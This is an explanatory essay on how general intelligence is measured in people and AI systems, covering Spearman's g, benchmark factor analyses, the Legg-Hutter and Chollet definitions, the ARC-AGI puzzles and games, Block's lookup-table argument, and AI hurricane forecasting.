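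In *General Intelligence* (1904), the English psychologist Charles Spearman found the pattern in a few small groups, mostly of schoolchildren. He measured it with correlations, which are 0 if two sets of scores are unrelated, 1 if a rise in one always goes with a proportionate rise in the other, and negative if high scores on one test go with low scores on the other. At a village school, Spearman tested how well 24 children could tell apart similar sounds, lights and weights, and three people graded the children's cleverness or common sense. Scores for each of the three senses correlated positively with each of the three gradings, at 0.38 on average. At a boys' school, marks in classics, French, English and mathematics correlated with one another at 0.71.

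Spearman used "General Intelligence" to mean whatever the different measures of intelligence had in common, and left later research to find out what that was. Psychologists now call it the general factor, or g. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, a single factor typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the differences between people on a set of mental tests. Researchers using quite different sets of tests have found almost the same g, with correlations above 0.95. It also predicts how well people do in education and at work.

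### How much does one score reveal?

IQ scores have an average of 100 and a standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around the average, of 15 points. If two tests scored on this scale correlate at 0.5, people who score 130 on one (two standard deviations above average) will score 115 on the other, on average (one standard deviation above). The predicted score is closer to the average because part of the first score came from things that don't help with the second test, such as practice at the first test's kind of puzzle or luck on the day.

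One good result is a sound reason to expect more good results, but a poor guide to exactly how good they will be. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 88 per cent of people who get 130 on the first test will be above average on the second, but only about 12 per cent will reach 130 again, compared with 2 per cent of people in general.

### Why do people's abilities go together?

The simplest explanation is that people differ in one underlying ability that every test draws on. But *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* points out that after a century of work, researchers still don't agree on what this ability is, how it works in the brain or how it develops.

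Godfrey Thomson, another British psychologist, showed in 1916 that the correlations could arise without any such ability. If a mind had 100 small, unrelated components and each test used 50 of them, picked at random, two tests would share 25 on average. That is half of what each test uses, so their scores would correlate at about 0.5, even though the mind has no general ability. Hans Eysenck and Arthur Jensen, who defended g, objected that some very narrow tests are closely related to g, although in Thomson's model they should use few components. They also noted that brain damage sometimes destroys one specific ability and leaves the rest intact.

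Improving one ability might also help improve another. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development* followed 785 people aged 14 to 25 and tested 566 of them twice, about a year and a half apart. Those who started with larger vocabularies improved more at reasoning puzzles, and those who started better at the puzzles gained more vocabulary. A model in which the two abilities boost each other fitted these changes better than a model with a single underlying ability. All of these explanations may be partly true.

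We can use g to predict people's scores without knowing which explanation is right, but we need to know before we apply the same prediction to something that isn't a person. If g comes from components that human minds share, or from the way children's abilities develop together, we have no reason to expect the same correlations in a solver with different components and a different history.

A correlation found in one group can also fail to hold for a different kind of member. Children who do well in arithmetic tend to do well in geography, but a pocket calculator can do arithmetic and no geography. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that language models can score above the human average on IQ tests, but deny that this makes the models generally intelligent at a human level. They say that skill at such puzzles, at best, correlates with a certain kind of wider ability in humans.

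### How much should a solved maze change our minds?

We can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much a result should change our opinion. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 10,000 systems, of which 100 have general intelligence and 9,900 were built only for mazes. The general systems solve a certain maze 95 per cent of the time and the narrow ones 90 per cent, so 95 general systems and 8,910 narrow ones will solve it. If all we know about a system is that it solved the maze, the chance that it is general is 95 in 9,005, or about 1.05 per cent, compared with 1 per cent before the test.

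The result is very weak evidence of generality because general systems are only 1.06 times as likely as narrow ones to solve the maze (the likelihood ratio). To get a larger ratio, we need a test that narrow systems usually fail. Suppose general systems pass an unfamiliar task 80 per cent of the time and narrow ones 10 per cent, and we can use up to three unrelated tasks of this sort.

| Test | General systems that pass | Narrow systems that pass | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a system that passes is general |
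|---|---|---|---|---|
| The maze | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 1.05% |
| One unfamiliar task | 80% | 10% | 8 | 7.5% |
| Two unrelated tasks | 64% | 1% | 64 | 39% |
| Three unrelated tasks | 51% | 0.1% | 512 | 84% |

About half of the general systems fail to pass all three tasks, yet passing them is far better evidence than solving the maze.

The ratio grows as quickly as the table shows only if the tasks are varied enough that a narrow system passing one by luck is no more likely to pass the next. Three more mazes, even unfamiliar ones, would not meet this condition, because whatever trick solved the first would probably solve them too.

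The system must also not have been trained on the tasks. Narrow systems trained on them might pass each one 70 per cent of the time, and passing all three would then raise the chance that a system is general only from 1 per cent to 1.5 per cent.

Failing the maze lowers the chance that a system is general from 1 per cent to about 0.5 per cent, because general systems fail it half as often as narrow ones. Failing at least one of the three unfamiliar tasks lowers the chance by about the same amount, because general systems often fail at least one too.

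### Do AI models have a general factor of their own?

The correlations between people's scores on different tasks don't apply to machines, but AI models might have correlations of their own. Researchers can check by treating models as the test-takers and benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks for AI) as the tests.

Early studies disagreed about how many factors explain the differences between models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) describes a 2023 study that found three factors among 29 language models: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Ilić and Gignac then examined 591 models on 12 tests and found that a general factor accounted for about 66 per cent of the differences. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, so a model two standard deviations above average on one test would be about one and a half above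 on another. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because comprehension in the earlier study correlated with both of the other factors. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts partly to the choice of tests. Psychologists spent decades assembling tests that cover most of human intelligence, and nobody has yet done this for AI.

Later studies have mostly found one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor accounted for 75 per cent of the differences among 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks. *AGC-Bench* (2026) found a similar factor for creativity, which accounted for about 82 per cent of the differences among 83 models across six areas of creative work.

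Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, went further and put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. They had only 1,324 scores, fewer than a fifth of the possible combinations, so they needed a way to compare models that had never taken the same test. They assumed that

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 per cent, and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. The researchers gave WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and an α of 1. GPT-4 came out at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65, so the formula predicts WinoGrande scores of 83 and 93 per cent.

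Using one number per model, the formula accounted for a surprising amount of the variation in scores, averaging 81 per cent on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. The exceptions suggest some specialisation. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on a coding benchmark, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on one that involves images. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number can't fully capture a model's abilities.

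The research group Epoch AI, where several of them work, uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI compares the index to an IQ test, but the units are arbitrary. The group set GPT-5's score at 150 to fix the scale, so the score does not mean an IQ of 150. Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score even if it is very capable in its own field.

A network that only solves mazes wouldn't get a score, since the index requires results on at least four benchmarks. Studies like these cover models that can attempt a wide range of tests. They give us reason to expect a language model that scores highly in mathematics to do well at coding too, but no reason to expect the maze network to do well at other tasks.

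Test scores don't put models and people on one scale, because no single ranking of the tests by difficulty fits both groups. Most people find certain abstract visual puzzles easy and do little better than chance on doctoral-level science questions, while many models have struggled with the puzzles and done well on the questions.

### Age, size and training data

Newer models tend to be better at everything, which could produce a general factor by itself. Suppose a study gives two tests to equal numbers of old and new models. Among models of the same age, the two scores are unrelated, but the new models score two standard deviations higher on both tests. Across all the models, the scores correlate at 0.5 because new models score high on both tests and old ones score low on both.

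A third factor can also greatly distort correlations between people's abilities. In one of Spearman's samples, people with sharper senses seemed less intelligent, but the correlation became positive once Spearman allowed for age. The sample was too small for either correlation to be reliable.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* found that among 19 AI models tested on the same five benchmarks, the general factor accounted for 90 per cent of the differences in scores. The study then tried to remove the effect of release dates by comparing each model's scores with those expected for its date, and the figure fell to 77 per cent. Progress over time therefore explains only part of the general factor.

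The "fall" in the study's title is less certain. The factor accounted for 92 per cent of the differences among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77 per cent among those released in the following six months. The paper attributes the drop to companies starting to specialise. But only seven models in each period had complete results, and no second factor passed a statistical test.

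Model size could also be responsible. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of about 0.6 between the general factor and the number of parameters (adjustable values) in a model. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports that Kearns also found a single main factor that correlates with size. But a correlation of 0.6 leaves nearly two-thirds of the differences in the general factor unexplained. A larger network might also do better on many tests because it has more general ability, in which case size and general ability wouldn't be competing explanations.

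Shared training data is harder to rule out. Most language models learn from overlapping collections of text from the internet. Identical training text couldn't explain why some models do better than others, but companies use different amounts of text and select it with different care. A model that has learned from more and better text will probably know more about law, chemistry and programming. Ilić and Gignac thought their factor was closer to achievement than to intelligence. They found good evidence that it reflected accumulated knowledge and little evidence that it reflected the ability to reason about new problems.

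Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and a developer who improves it gets better results on everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers work on each one because customers want all of them. A high score on one test then predicts high scores on others because companies with the money and skill to improve one ability usually improve the rest.

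In the same analysis, Greg Burnham found a weak second factor, which he named "Claudiness". Models that score high on it are good at long tasks on a computer but worse at vision and mathematics, and Claude models scored highest. Burnham regards this as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a side effect. The large sums that developers spend on specialised training data are also some evidence for it, though such training might turn out to transfer well to other tasks.

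In the deep world, the models with the best scores elsewhere should still do best on a task that no developer has worked on, while in the contingent world their advantage should largely disappear. Burnham suggests testing this with a benchmark for something unusual, but notes that outsiders don't know what the models were trained on, so they can't be sure what is unusual for those models.

Release dates can also inflate correlations between AI benchmarks. Across its collection of benchmarks, Epoch AI found a typical correlation of 0.68 between tests from different fields, such as mathematics and coding, and 0.79 between tests from the same field. The small gap seems to be evidence for a deep general ability, but Epoch AI warns that any two benchmarks covering many years of models will tend to correlate, because almost any test ranks a 2019 model below a 2025 one.

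### Strange successes and strange failures

Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be far better than people at some things and far worse at others, and sometimes to make mistakes that hardly any person would. They call this "strange intelligence". They conclude that one success or one bizarre failure doesn't show whether a system has a broad range of abilities.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel take their example of a bizarre failure from image recognition. Researchers can alter a picture so slightly that people see no difference, yet a program that labelled the original correctly mislabels the altered version. Ilyas and colleagues showed in 2019 that such programs respond consistently to features of images that people can't see, which counts against critics who have taken these mistakes as proof that the program never understood the picture. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the mistakes to optical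 illusions, which fool people without proving that people are stupid.

Human abilities tend to fail in familiar combinations, so if a person with normal eyesight mistook a strawberry for a poodle, we would worry about what else had gone wrong. We don't know which abilities fail together in an image program, so we can't infer other faults from the same mistake. The mistake still matters to anyone who wants to use the program to sort fruit. Failure at many unrelated tasks, however, is good evidence that a system's range is narrow.

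Chilson and Schwitzgebel distrust a single scale for general intelligence because the ranking can depend on how much weight each ability gets. Suppose one system scores 90 for language and 30 for navigation, and another scores 50 and 80. With equal weights, the second has the higher average, 65 to 60. If language counts double, the first has the higher average, 70 to 60. The ranking doesn't depend on the weights only when one system is at least as good as the other at everything.

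Chilson and Schwitzgebel are less convincing when they say, following the psychologist Howard Gardner, that different intellectual skills are poorly correlated in people. The evidence for g is that people's scores on different mental tests are positively correlated, and the correlations are even stronger among language models. When scores are correlated this strongly, different ways of weighting the skills will usually give similar rankings, and a single number loses less information. Chilson and Schwitzgebel could reply that the tests cover only a small part of intelligence. Grasping objects, following speech and noticing that someone is upset also take intelligence, and few benchmarks for language models measure them.

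### Is anything generally intelligent?

Four scholars at the University of California San Diego, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, argued in a 2026 comment in *Nature* that current language models are generally intelligent. According to Johnson, who described the comment for the university, they define general intelligence as strong performance across many domains, including mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work. They say it doesn't require perfection, a body, a humanlike mind or mastery of every task, since no person has all of these. Models sometimes make things up, but the scholars don't think this rules out general intelligence, because people have false memories.

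They consider increasingly demanding levels of evidence rather than one decisive test. The lowest is ordinary conversation, where GPT-4.5 passed for human 73 per cent of the time in a Turing test, more often than the people did. The next is expert performance, such as winning gold medals at academic olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. They judge that the best models have reached both levels. They don't require the highest level, revolutionary scientific discovery, because few people reach it.

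This argument relies on success in many fields, so it avoids the mistake of inferring general intelligence from a single success. It is weaker where it treats evidence about models in the same way as evidence about people. As with chess, success at an olympiad is weaker evidence of wider abilities in a machine than in a teenager, especially if the developer trained the model heavily on olympiad problems. The breadth that Chen and colleagues describe is real in either of Burnham's worlds, but we would expect it to extend much further than what the developers worked on only in the deep world.

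At the other extreme, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, by the AI pioneer Yann LeCun and three colleagues, argues that even people are not generally intelligent. Its main example is Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest chess player ever. According to the paper, Carlsen is bad at chess compared with a computer and seems good only because other people are worse. The paper also argues that evolution made us good at what our ancestors needed to do, and that we don't notice what we're bad at.

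Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, the brain is general because it could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. LeCun and colleagues reply that people never have enough of these and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

Simple arithmetic supports the reply. A rule that gives a yes or no answer for every combination of ten yes-or-no facts has to cover 1,024 combinations, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules, a number with 309 digits. Almost none of these rules has a pattern, so the only way to learn a typical one is to memorise all 1,024 answers. With 100 facts, there would be about 10³⁰ answers, more than any brain or computer could hold.

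But this counts against every finite system equally. If being general means being able to learn all possible rules, then nothing is general, and the word can't distinguish a person from a pocket calculator. Chilson and Schwitzgebel more usefully treat generality as a matter of range, and Carlsen's range is far wider than a chess program's.

Much of this dispute is therefore about where to set the standard. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, uses several definitions to check the claim that current systems are generally intelligent because they outperform a well-educated adult on many mental tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held under a definition based on performance but not under one based on how efficiently a system learns new skills.

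LeCun and colleagues want to judge AI by how fast it adapts to new tasks and how many it can learn, rather than how many it can already do. Chen and colleagues could accept every result of such a test and still call today's models generally intelligent. But the results would help us tell which of Burnham's two worlds we live in, and so how far we can trust a high score on one task to predict success at another.

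## How can general intelligence be measured, if not by skill at one task?

A measure of general intelligence needs a way to choose and weight many different tasks, unlike Chis-Ciure and Levin's measure of search efficiency. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed including every task that a computer could set and weighting the tasks by a mathematical rule. Chollet would include only tasks that matter to people and measure how efficiently a system learns them, instead of how well it ends up doing them.

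### A sum over every environment

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) begin by defining intelligence informally as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that chooses actions. After each action, the environment gives the agent an observation and a reward, a number that shows how well things are going. In a maze, for example, the agent might step in one of four directions, observe which ways are open, and receive a reward at the exit. Nobody tells the agent what earns a reward, so it has to find out, as an animal does when a trainer teaches it with treats.

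An agent's intelligence is then

Υ = sum over all environments of 2^(−K) × V

V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print zeros in a loop, but most random strings of that length need a program about as long as the string itself. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight in the sum.

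The environments can't all have the same weight, because there are infinitely many of them. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. In an intelligence test, the expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8, but then gives 58. Someone who answers 10 is using Occam's razor, perhaps without knowing it. Legg and Hutter want agents that use it well to score higher on average, which requires giving simple environments more weight.

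To see how the weights work, suppose a specialist gets a perfect score in one 10-bit environment and zero in all others. A generalist scores 0.5 in each of fifty 10-bit environments.

| Agent | Environments | Score in each | Weight of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | one of 10 bits | 1 | 1/1,024 | 0.001 |
| Generalist | fifty of 10 bits | 0.5 | 1/1,024 | 0.024 |
| Specialist in a simpler environment | one of 3 bits | 1 | 1/8 | 0.125 |

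When all the environments are equally complex, the generalist scores 25 times as much as the specialist. But if the specialist's only environment has a complexity of 3 bits, the specialist scores about five times as much as the generalist, although it still can't do anything else. It would outscore the generalist if that environment had any complexity up to 5 bits.

Legg and Hutter give Deep Blue as an example of a specialist with a very low score. Chess takes a fairly long program to describe, so it has little weight in the score, and Deep Blue can't do anything else. They think a very basic program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards would score higher, since it could learn simple patterns in a great many environments. They don't know how well people would do, because much of the human brain is specialised for handling information from the senses.

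*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100 bits. A hundred bits is about twelve characters of ordinary computer text, and an environment with traffic, grammar or other people presumably takes far more to describe.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the use of Occam's razor to justify giving simpler environments more weight. There is good reason to doubt this justification, because Occam's razor is advice about which explanation to believe, and it doesn't follow that success in those environments is more important. One of Legg and Hutter's environments rewards the agent for alternating between "up" and "down". Driving across a city is much better evidence of intelligence, but it would get far less weight.

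### Simple in which language?

The length of a program depends on the programming language. Legg and Hutter therefore have to define complexity relative to a reference machine, an idealised computer with its own language. Someone could design a machine with a three-bit command for chess.

Mathematicians can often ignore the choice of machine, because it changes the complexity of anything by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates one machine's language into the other's. A few bits make no practical difference to the complexity of a long string. In Legg and Hutter's formula, however, each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. A drop from 10 bits to 3 multiplies the weight by 128, which was enough to reverse the ranking in the table.

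Legg and Hutter acknowledged that the ranking of agents could change with the reference machine. They suggested using a simple one and expected the choice to matter little for highly intelligent agents. But in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that the choice can almost completely determine an agent's score. For example, a reference machine could give 99.9 per cent of the total weight to an environment in which pressing A first brings the maximum reward for ever and pressing B first brings nothing for ever. Every agent that begins with A would then score more than 0.999, and every agent that begins with B would score less than 0.001, whatever else they can do.

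Leike and Hutter use similar constructions to show that any program, even one that does nothing, can score as close to the maximum as we like on a suitable machine. AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on its own machine, can score close to zero on another. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

Leike and Hutter call these machines unnatural, and no one would choose them in practice, but no one has found a principled way to say which machines are natural. Requiring a machine that is easy to describe in the language of some standard machine would raise the same problem, because we would have to choose the standard machine.

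No program can calculate K for every environment either, so Legg and Hutter offer their formula as a definition, not a test. They suggest estimating the score from a sample of randomly generated environments. They knew of only one formal definition that had led to a usable test, José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test, which uses a version of complexity that a computer can calculate. In one part, people continue sequences of letters. The sequence a, d, g, j, which continues with m, has a complexity of 9. The sequence a, a, z, c, y, e, x alternates between two simpler sequences, so it continues with g, and its complexity is 12.

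### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet thinks it is a mistake to look for one scale for all possible minds, and compares intelligence to physical fitness. People who run well tend to swim and climb well too, so it makes sense to speak of general fitness. But even the fittest person could not survive on the surface of Venus. Like LeCun and colleagues, Chollet thinks human intelligence has similar limits. Anyone who measures intelligence therefore has to choose a range of tasks first, and Chollet chooses tasks that people can do.

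Within that range, Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. In slightly simplified notation, the formula is

I = average over tasks of ω × θ × Σ p × GD / (P + E)

- ω is how much we value skill at the task, and θ is the level of skill that we count as good enough.
- The sum Σ covers every course of training that brings the system up to that level, and p is the probability of each. A system that reaches the level only half the time gets about half the credit.
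- P stands for priors, meaning how much of the solution the system already contained before training.
- E is experience, the amount of relevant information that training provided and the system had not yet absorbed. If a slow learner needs the same lesson ten times, all ten count.
- GD is generalisation difficulty. It measures how far the solution goes beyond what the system started with and the simplest program that would have done perfectly in training.

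Chollet illustrates generalisation with points on a line. A learner is shown that −0.75 is labelled "false" and 0.15 is labelled "true". One of the simplest rules that fit both points labels numbers above zero "true" and all others "false". If the learner is tested on −0.1 and the right answer is "true", this rule fails. A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one would succeed, because −0.1 is closer to 0.15.

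P, E and GD are all divided by the length of the shortest program that solves the task. Suppose two systems each start with a fifth of the solution, so P is 0.2, and face a task with a GD of 0.4. Let ω × θ be 1, and suppose that both systems always succeed. The quick learner needs an E of 0.8, so its score is 0.4 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.4. The slow learner needs an E of 3.8, so its score is 0.4 / (0.2 + 3.8) = 0.1. They end up with the same skill, so a test of that skill alone would not show that the quick learner had learned four times as efficiently.

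The formula also gives no credit for skill that comes entirely from examples or built-in knowledge. If a developer supplies enough examples to cover every situation in the test, the simplest program that fits the examples will also pass the test, so GD and the system's score for that task are both zero. A maze program whose author wrote the whole method by hand starts with a P of 1 and has nothing left to generalise, so it also scores zero however many mazes it solves.

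Chollet doesn't present this as the only correct definition. No one can calculate it exactly, because it relies on the same kind of program length as Legg and Hutter's. The weights are also a matter of judgement, but here they are explicit, as the values ω, instead of implicit in the choice of a machine.

Legg and Hutter object to including efficiency in a definition of intelligence. They say that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. This is a good objection to counting brain size or computing time, but Chollet's formula counts neither. Legg and Hutter's measure also favours agents that learn quickly from experience. The two measures differ mainly on prior knowledge, which lowers a system's score in Chollet's formula but doesn't affect it in Legg and Hutter's.

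### Coloured grids

Chollet turned the definition into a test in 2019. Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver has to work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. The test can't measure the terms in the formula, but it tries to hold them steady:

- The puzzles require only what psychologists call core knowledge, which people seem to have from a very early age. It includes the idea that objects persist, that some things pursue goals, small numbers and basic geometry.
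- Each puzzle comes with only a few examples.
- Every puzzle has its own rule, and the official score depends on puzzles that developers can't see.

The winner of a 2020 competition solved only about 20 per cent of the hidden puzzles, by trying huge numbers of combinations of operations written by people. Language models also did badly until developers built them to reason at length before answering, as OpenAI did with o1 and o3. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests, describes these reasoning models as the first language models to adapt to new puzzles at all. In 2025 the foundation added ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles take people about five minutes on average, compared with 30 seconds for the earlier ones.

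Models turned out to be able to gain skill at these tests through extensive practice as well. A developer can have a model invent puzzles in the same style, solve them and check the solutions. The developer then trains the model on the reasoning that worked, and repeats the process until the model has practised on millions of puzzles. A hidden puzzle is then likely to resemble at least one of them.

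The foundation believes that something like this happened with leading models, whether or not their developers intended it. When it tested Google's Gemini 3, the prompt gave the grids as numbers and mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor colours. Yet in its reasoning, the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC-AGI uses for those numbers. This is good evidence that the model's training data included the ARC-AGI format, but not that it included the hidden puzzles.

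Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winner of this year's competition solved 91.25 per cent of the hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, up from 24 per cent for last year's winner. Entrants build their systems specifically for these puzzles, so even a score this high doesn't show what else the systems could learn.

### Games without instructions

In March 2026 the foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games. A player sees a screen of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. An AI model is told that it is playing a game and should win, but not what the keys do or what counts as winning. It has to experiment, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan how to reach it.

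The designers also tried to keep the games from resembling one another. They considered two games probably too similar if a single program could solve both and was at least 50 per cent shorter than two separate solutions combined. Like Legg and Hutter's K, this check relies on program length, but in a form that people can use.

The foundation says that people can solve all of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them completed every level on their first attempt.

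A model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. For each level that it completes, the score is

(actions by people / actions by the model)²

up to a limit slightly above the human standard. If people need 10 actions and the model needs 20, it gets 25 per cent. If it needs 100, it gets 1 per cent. Later levels count for more than early ones. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can think for as long as it likes between them.

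At the launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, with 0.5 per cent. Extra software could raise such scores greatly, but not reliably. According to the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, a team at Duke University wrote software to help models with three of the public games. When the foundation tried it on other games, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0 to 97.1 per cent on one and stayed at 0 on another. The foundation therefore excludes software designed for the games from its official results, so that they measure the model's intelligence rather than the programmers'.

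A model's memory also made a great difference. In the foundation's standard set-up, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported results for GPT-5.6 Sol with two settings that also let it keep its earlier reasoning and condense a long history. With both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the standard set-up.

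The foundation has since reported results both with the standard set-up and with the memory features that a model's developer provides. The September figures below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December figures come from Faisal.

| Model | Reported in 2026 | Standard set-up | With the developer's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
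| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

The standard set-up is fairer for comparing models from different companies, because they all work under the same conditions. The results with memory features seem closer to a fair comparison with people, who could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. Memory also mattered more than reasoning effort. Across all reasoning-effort settings, GPT-6 Astra scored at least 96.7 per cent with its memory features on, compared with 17.5 to 62.7 per cent in the standard set-up.

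GPT-6 Astra also needed fewer actions than people did. In a run that scored 98.6 per cent, it used about half as many actions on average as the median person who completed the level, and fewer on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could finish the games, but leading models tend to play about as efficiently as people once they have worked out the rules. Astra's notes suggest that it worked them out. It recorded objects, rules and plans in its own compact shorthand, with entries such as how far to extend one mechanism before retracting another.

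### Why a perfect score is not proof

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that people may look back on it as the first AGI, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation, but does not claim that Astra is AGI. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

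The games cover only a small part of that range. Their rules are fixed, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and winning is clearly defined. Someone who starts a business or brings up a child can't count on any of this. When the foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a top score would not be proof of AGI, so it isn't changing its standard now. It plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas as well as known ones.

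Using fewer actions than a person doesn't prove that GPT-6 Astra is the more efficient learner in Chollet's sense. Chollet's formula divides by priors as well as experience, and the number of actions measures only experience within the game. Astra had learned from a vast amount of material before its first move, and we don't know how much of that helped. People also bring a lifetime of experience, often including video games.

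The answer also depends on which resource we count. Astra's 99.9 per cent run cost about $18,800 for 55 games, or $342 a game. The foundation paid its human players about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. Astra therefore used fewer actions than the human players but cost more per game. Chollet's paper lists time, energy and risk as other resources that a measure of efficiency could include.

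Still, these results are much stronger evidence of general ability than a solved maze. A program built only for mazes would fail nearly all of these games, and a model that had memorised the public games would gain little, because the hidden ones have largely different rules. Practice on many similar games could have helped, as it seems to have done with the coloured grids, but the model would still have to apply what it had learned to new rules.

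### A table with every answer

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could pass the Turing test, apparently without being intelligent at all. A machine passes this test if judges who exchange typed messages with it can't tell it from a person. Block's machine, as Legg and Hutter describe it, contains only an enormous table of questions and answers. A conversation of limited length can go in only a finite number of ways, so a large enough table could hold a sensible reply for every point in every possible conversation. The machine would look up each reply without understanding the conversation.

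The argument applies to any finite test of behaviour alone, and even to Legg and Hutter's formula. Leike and Hutter prove that a table of AIXI's first moves, with one entry for each possible history, can score as close to AIXI as we like. The table can be finite because their version of the measure gives almost no weight to rewards far in the future.

Legg and Hutter reply that a machine that can succeed in a huge range of environments has the ability they set out to measure, however absurd its method. Under Chollet's formula, the table scores zero, because it holds every solution from the start and has nothing to generalise. But we could assign that score only by finding out how the machine works or where it came from, because its answers would look the same as an intelligent agent's.

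In practice, nobody could build the table. A screen in ARC-AGI-3 has 4,096 cells, each in one of 16 colours, which allows about 10⁴⁹³² different pictures. The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. So any real system that copes with most of the screens it might meet must be using patterns that many of them share.

This reply fails if the maker of the table knows the test in advance, because the table then needs to contain only the winning moves, which take up very little room. The ARC Prize Foundation has published a program that works this way. It replays recorded human moves and scores 100 per cent on all 25 public games, so the foundation never counts those games in its official results. Keeping the questions secret is not enough if they closely resemble public ones, because a system can prepare by practising on millions of similar ones.

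## How far does the skill of a specialised AI system reach?

Google DeepMind's hurricane model can only forecast the weather, but it is very useful. According to The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, Dan Brown of the US National Hurricane Center considers it one of the centre's best aids for predicting a storm's path and strength. On average, the model's three-day forecasts are as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models, which gives people an extra day to prepare or leave.

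Google DeepMind's model learned from nearly 20 terabytes of atmospheric data and the records of almost 5,000 storms, according to the company's *WeatherNext* (2026). Traditional models instead calculate a storm's path from the equations of physics. In Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), the meteorologist Michael Lowry reports that up to 6 September this year, DeepMind's model beat the centre's official track forecasts by as much as 30 per cent at five days. Its forecasts of storm strength were only about as good as the official ones.

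Predicting a storm's track and predicting its strength can require different skills. Last season, an AI model from the European weather centre predicted storm tracks about as well as DeepMind's. But Lowry reports that the European model's forecasts of strength were worse than simple estimates based on past averages. Large-scale winds steer a storm, while its strength depends on small-scale processes near the core. Kieu (2026), in *Why AI has trouble predicting the fury of hurricane intensity*, adds that data on those processes are scarce because hurricanes develop largely over the open ocean. The European developers have since added a correction, which cut the error in strength to a third when they tested it on last year's storms.

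DeepMind's model does well at both, but its developers can't fully explain how it does so from data with only one point every 28 kilometres. Lowry says in KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026) that forecasters don't know why AI models get a forecast right or wrong. That makes it hard to predict which storms a model will forecast badly, so the centre blends several models and has people check them against live satellite and aircraft data.

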